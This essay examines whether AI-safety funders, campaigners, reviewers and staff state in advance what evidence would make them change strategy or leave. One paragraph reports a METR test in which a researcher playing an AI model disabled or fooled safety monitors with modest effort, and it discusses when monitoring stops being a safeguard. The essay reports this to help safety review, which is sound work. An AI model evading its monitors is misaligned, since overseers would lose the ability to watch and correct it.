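Barbara Levitt and James March wrote in 1988 about "superstitious learning", in which people in an organisation feel sure they have learned from experience although their actions had little to do with the results. People can easily make this mistake when many things affect an outcome and the outcome is years away. Organisations in that position would probably publish figures for whatever they can count and say little about whether another strategy would have done better.

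Coefficient Giving tracks how much money it grants. It recognises that spending isn't the goal, but treats the rising total as a sign that it is finding many good opportunities. It has also simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Such speed may be right if powerful AI is close, but it would raise the total even if the opportunities were no better than before, so the total is poor evidence about the strategy.

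PauseAI UK can count marchers. It has sketched a future in which its protests double in size every seven months until a million people march and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations on a pause. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* compared this with a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts in February 2029. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, the march would by then have

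300 × 2^(36/7) ≈ 10,600

people. It would not reach a million until about the end of 2032. PauseAI has a possible answer, because da Rui and Fournes expect a sudden event to bring in far more people than steady growth would. That may happen, but it also means slow growth can never count against the strategy. PauseAI UK could still use its own figure, which implies about 1,200 marchers in April 2027, and say what it would do if only 400 came.

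Slow feedback is therefore a decent excuse for not stating a condition about the final result, but a weaker excuse for not stating one about the early steps.

### Nobody's job

Chris Argyris argued in 1977 that organisations are good at correcting their performance but bad at questioning their goals. He compared them to a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets cold but can't judge whether its setting is right. If he is right, organisations will evaluate their programmes but not their choice of strategy, unless somebody has the job of examining it.

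80,000 Hours evaluates its impact centrally, and its chief executive decides which programmes to start or close. But in 2025 the organisation planned to do "little to no" investigation of careers outside AI. That frees up staff, but it also means that each year the organisation will know less about the strategy it would have to return to if the AI strategy proved inferior. One critic complained that it was treating the comparison of problems as finished. Arden Koehler replied that organisations always need some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but somebody has to keep checking that the intermediate goal still leads there. Another reader wanted the AI work to become a separate organisation, which would have kept both strategies running. Staff replied that the real decision was how to use the people and website 80,000 Hours already had.

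Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave part of this job to a team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. Joe Carlsmith, who joined the team in 2019 and later led it, describes its work in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The team wanted even a reader who distrusted the staff to be able to follow their reasoning and either accept it or show where it went wrong, which few funders attempt. But the team's best-known reports were about AI itself, such as how fast it might transform the economy and whether it might seize power, so they did not settle which grants would do more good. Coefficient Giving now has a separate team planning for powerful AI within the next few years, while its other teams hedge across different possible arrival dates. A rule for when to move money between those teams would be a natural first condition to state.

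### Telling opponents when you will give up

In 1974 the biologist John Maynard Smith modelled contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. In this model, now called the war of attrition, an animal that revealed when it would leave would lose to any rival willing to stay slightly longer.

Campaigners have a similar problem, because announcing when they would give up lets their opponents work out whether to hold out until then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resisting a campaign for a pause costs AI companies $50 million a year, and avoiding the pause is worth $120 million to them. If the campaign had promised to stop after two years, the companies would hold out, at a total cost of $100 million. If they expected it to last three years, resisting would cost $150 million and they would do better to give in. da Rui and Fournes also call the belief that a pause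 is impossible self-fulfilling, because it stops people from trying. A published date for giving up would strengthen that belief.

This is a serious argument against publishing for PauseAI and MIRI. It hardly applies to 80,000 Hours or Coefficient Giving, since few opponents would gain from knowing when a careers adviser plans to review its priorities.

### When silence is justified

An organisation may stay silent about these conditions because it fears losing donors or looking inconsistent, but those motives don't make its silence good for anyone else. It has a sound reason not to state them if doing so would help an opponent, or if it really can't say what the evidence would look like.

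Karnofsky made the case for the second in an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post. Listeners most wanted to know which capabilities would make Anthropic stop. Speaking only for himself, he said capability wasn't the deciding factor. If he had a strong enough case that a model wasn't trying to take over, he saw no good reason to pause, however capable it was. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. Between those cases, his answer depended on politics, and he didn't think he could "draw a line in the sand".

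That is reasonable for the middle cases, which are probably the ones a company will face. But Karnofsky could say more about when he would stop, including which signs he would count as concrete.

Evidence can also be irrelevant to the choice. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grants thinks most of the work is worth doing even if powerful AI is a long way off. If so, a condition about timelines would be useless. Conditions could still be useful for the funder's other assumptions, for instance that grantees can double or triple in size and keep doing good work.

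Fear of opponents is a reason not to publish a condition, but it doesn't explain why an organisation has no private one. PauseAI, for example, could write a condition and share it only with its board. Checking for a private condition is one way to tell whether this fear is an organisation's actual motive.

### Staff who say when they would leave

A single employee doesn't have to hold a coalition together and can resign without anyone's permission. When Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, he explained publicly what might make him leave Anthropic.

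Carlsmith's clearest condition is about speaking freely. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write what he likes about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he can't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, he will see that as "a strong reason to leave". By the end of January 2026, he had posted two long essays and a talk since announcing his move to Anthropic. That suggests the condition hadn't been met, though only he knows what else he would have liked to write.

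Carlsmith is much less specific about Anthropic's strategy. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future, and that a time may come when the company should drop out of the race on its own. His post doesn't specify what conditions would make that right, and a reader asked about them. He hopes he would admit his mistake and leave if he came to think he shouldn't be at Anthropic. But he won't commit in advance to resisting his colleagues' views, because he doesn't see a strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

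Carlsmith will receive shares in Anthropic and could lose a great deal of money if the company stopped. He takes this conflict of interest seriously and plans to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave. For now he is accepting the shares, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family. Another Anthropic employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. Such a pledge leaves part of the conflict in place, because someone who wants to give the money away still wants the shares to be valuable. Carlsmith's post may be most useful as a dated record of what he believed before he joined, which others can compare with what he says later.

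Threats to resign work better when many people make them together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. Everyone could see whether the demand had been met, and Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. The dispute wasn't about a safety strategy, but employees could make a similar threat over the release of a model that outside testers had called dangerous, for example.

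### Reviewers and funders

An outside reviewer doesn't lose a product when an assessment goes badly, so it can say what result would count as failure more easily than a developer can. METR reviews companies' risk assessments, including one by Anthropic on automated AI research. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher played an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

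That conclusion is close to a condition. METR could add that it will stop accepting monitoring as a safeguard once a model can plan such an attack without leaving readable notes. A developer whose strategy relies on monitoring would then know what would undermine that strategy. But METR reviews the risk, not the decision to build the model, and it depends on access that a company can withdraw.

Funders have more power because grants expire. Coefficient Giving is giving Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, more than $70 million over two years, and the research institute Epoch AI $68 million over three. Someone will have to decide whether to renew each grant, but the announcement doesn't mention any result that would count against renewal. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years. A funder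 could turn that prediction into a grant condition by agreeing with him beforehand how many active members "large" means, and ending the grant if PauseAI fell short.

Funders outside AI have tied payments to measured results, with mixed success. In 2015 the Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to pay for a project by the Indian charity Educate Girls according to how many girls enrolled in school and how much pupils learned. A separate research firm, IDinsight, measured both. After three years the charity had reached 116% of its enrolment target and 160% of its learning target. The vaccine alliance Gavi paid poorer countries $20 for each additional child they vaccinated, relying largely on the countries' own figures. When Stephen Lim and colleagues checked those figures against household surveys in 2008, they found that about 7.4 million additional children had been vaccinated, where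 governments had reported 13.9 million. An AI funder that ties a grant to a number should therefore pay someone other than the grantee to measure it.
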